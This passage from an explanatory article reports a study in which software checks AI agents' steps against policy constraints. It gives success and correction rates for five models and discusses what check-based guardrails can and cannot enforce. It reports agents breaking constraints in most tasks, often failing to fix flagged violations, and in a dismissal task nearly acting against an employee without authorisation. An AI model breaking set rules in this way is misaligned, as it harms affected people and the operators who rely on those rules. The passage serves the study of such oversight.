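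A program checks every step. If a step breaks a constraint, the program tells the model what was wrong and asks it to revise. Ye and colleagues report the share of tasks that models completed without any violation, and the share they completed when corrected violations are allowed. These are the results for five of the nine models, with reasoning turned on:

| Model | No violation | Corrected violations allowed |
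|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

The program intervenes only when a model breaks a constraint, so the middle column is roughly the success rate to expect without the program if any violation counts as a failure. By this standard, the checks more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's success rate but added only about six percentage points to GPT-5.2's. Ye and colleagues did not run the models without the program, so it is unknown how many more tasks the models would have completed by breaking the rules.

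Every model broke a constraint in more than half of the tasks. Accumulation alone could produce such a rate. If a model had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of seven constraint types, it would break at least one in 52% of tasks. Ye and colleagues did not test the constraints one at a time, so their results cannot separate accumulation from load or interference. The tasks also require correct answers to all the questions, which accounts for some of the failures.

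Models often failed to correct a violation even when the program identified exactly what was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, every other model corrected less than 60%, and o3 corrected only 19%. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed correct values while fixing wrong ones. A model that fixes one violation at a time can therefore create new ones, and it still has to find an action that satisfies all the constraints together.

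For prohibitions, however, checks in code solve part of the problem of combining rules. Suppose the shipping company's software rejects any booking that breaks the certified-port rule or the hub rule. It checks each rule separately and accepts a booking only if both checks pass, as under the deny-overrides method in access control. If the checks are correct and the software has accurate data on which conditions hold, it will block every forbidden booking, even under a combination of conditions that nobody has tested.

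For an order that is hazardous, urgent and bound for Asia, these two checks allow only the 18-day and 20-day routes. If the agent picks the 20-day route, the software accepts the booking, even though the urgency rule requires the 18-day route. The company could write a third check that compares journey times, but it would have to compare only the routes that satisfy the first two rules, so a programmer would be combining the rules by hand.

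Each check must also include any exceptions to its rule. If urgent cargo for Asia may skip the hub, the hub check has to include that exception, or it will block the 14-day route when that route is correct. Writing the checks separately is safe only if the company has first worked out which rules change each other. PRECEPT, which has a built-in ranking, also relies on its designers to work this out.

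A check that blocks actions also cannot make an agent do what a policy requires. In HANDBOOK.md, 592 of the 824 criteria require an outcome, and seven of the 65 tasks have no criteria about forbidden outcomes. In the dismissal task, blocking the first step would have protected the employee, but the agent would still have needed to refer the order to the right person. Software can check for a missing report or an unsent message before the agent finishes, if it can determine whether the case required one.

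Some conditions are also hard to express in code. A program can easily check whether an email came from the HR Director, but the model or a person would probably have to read the email to decide whether it authorises this particular dismissal.
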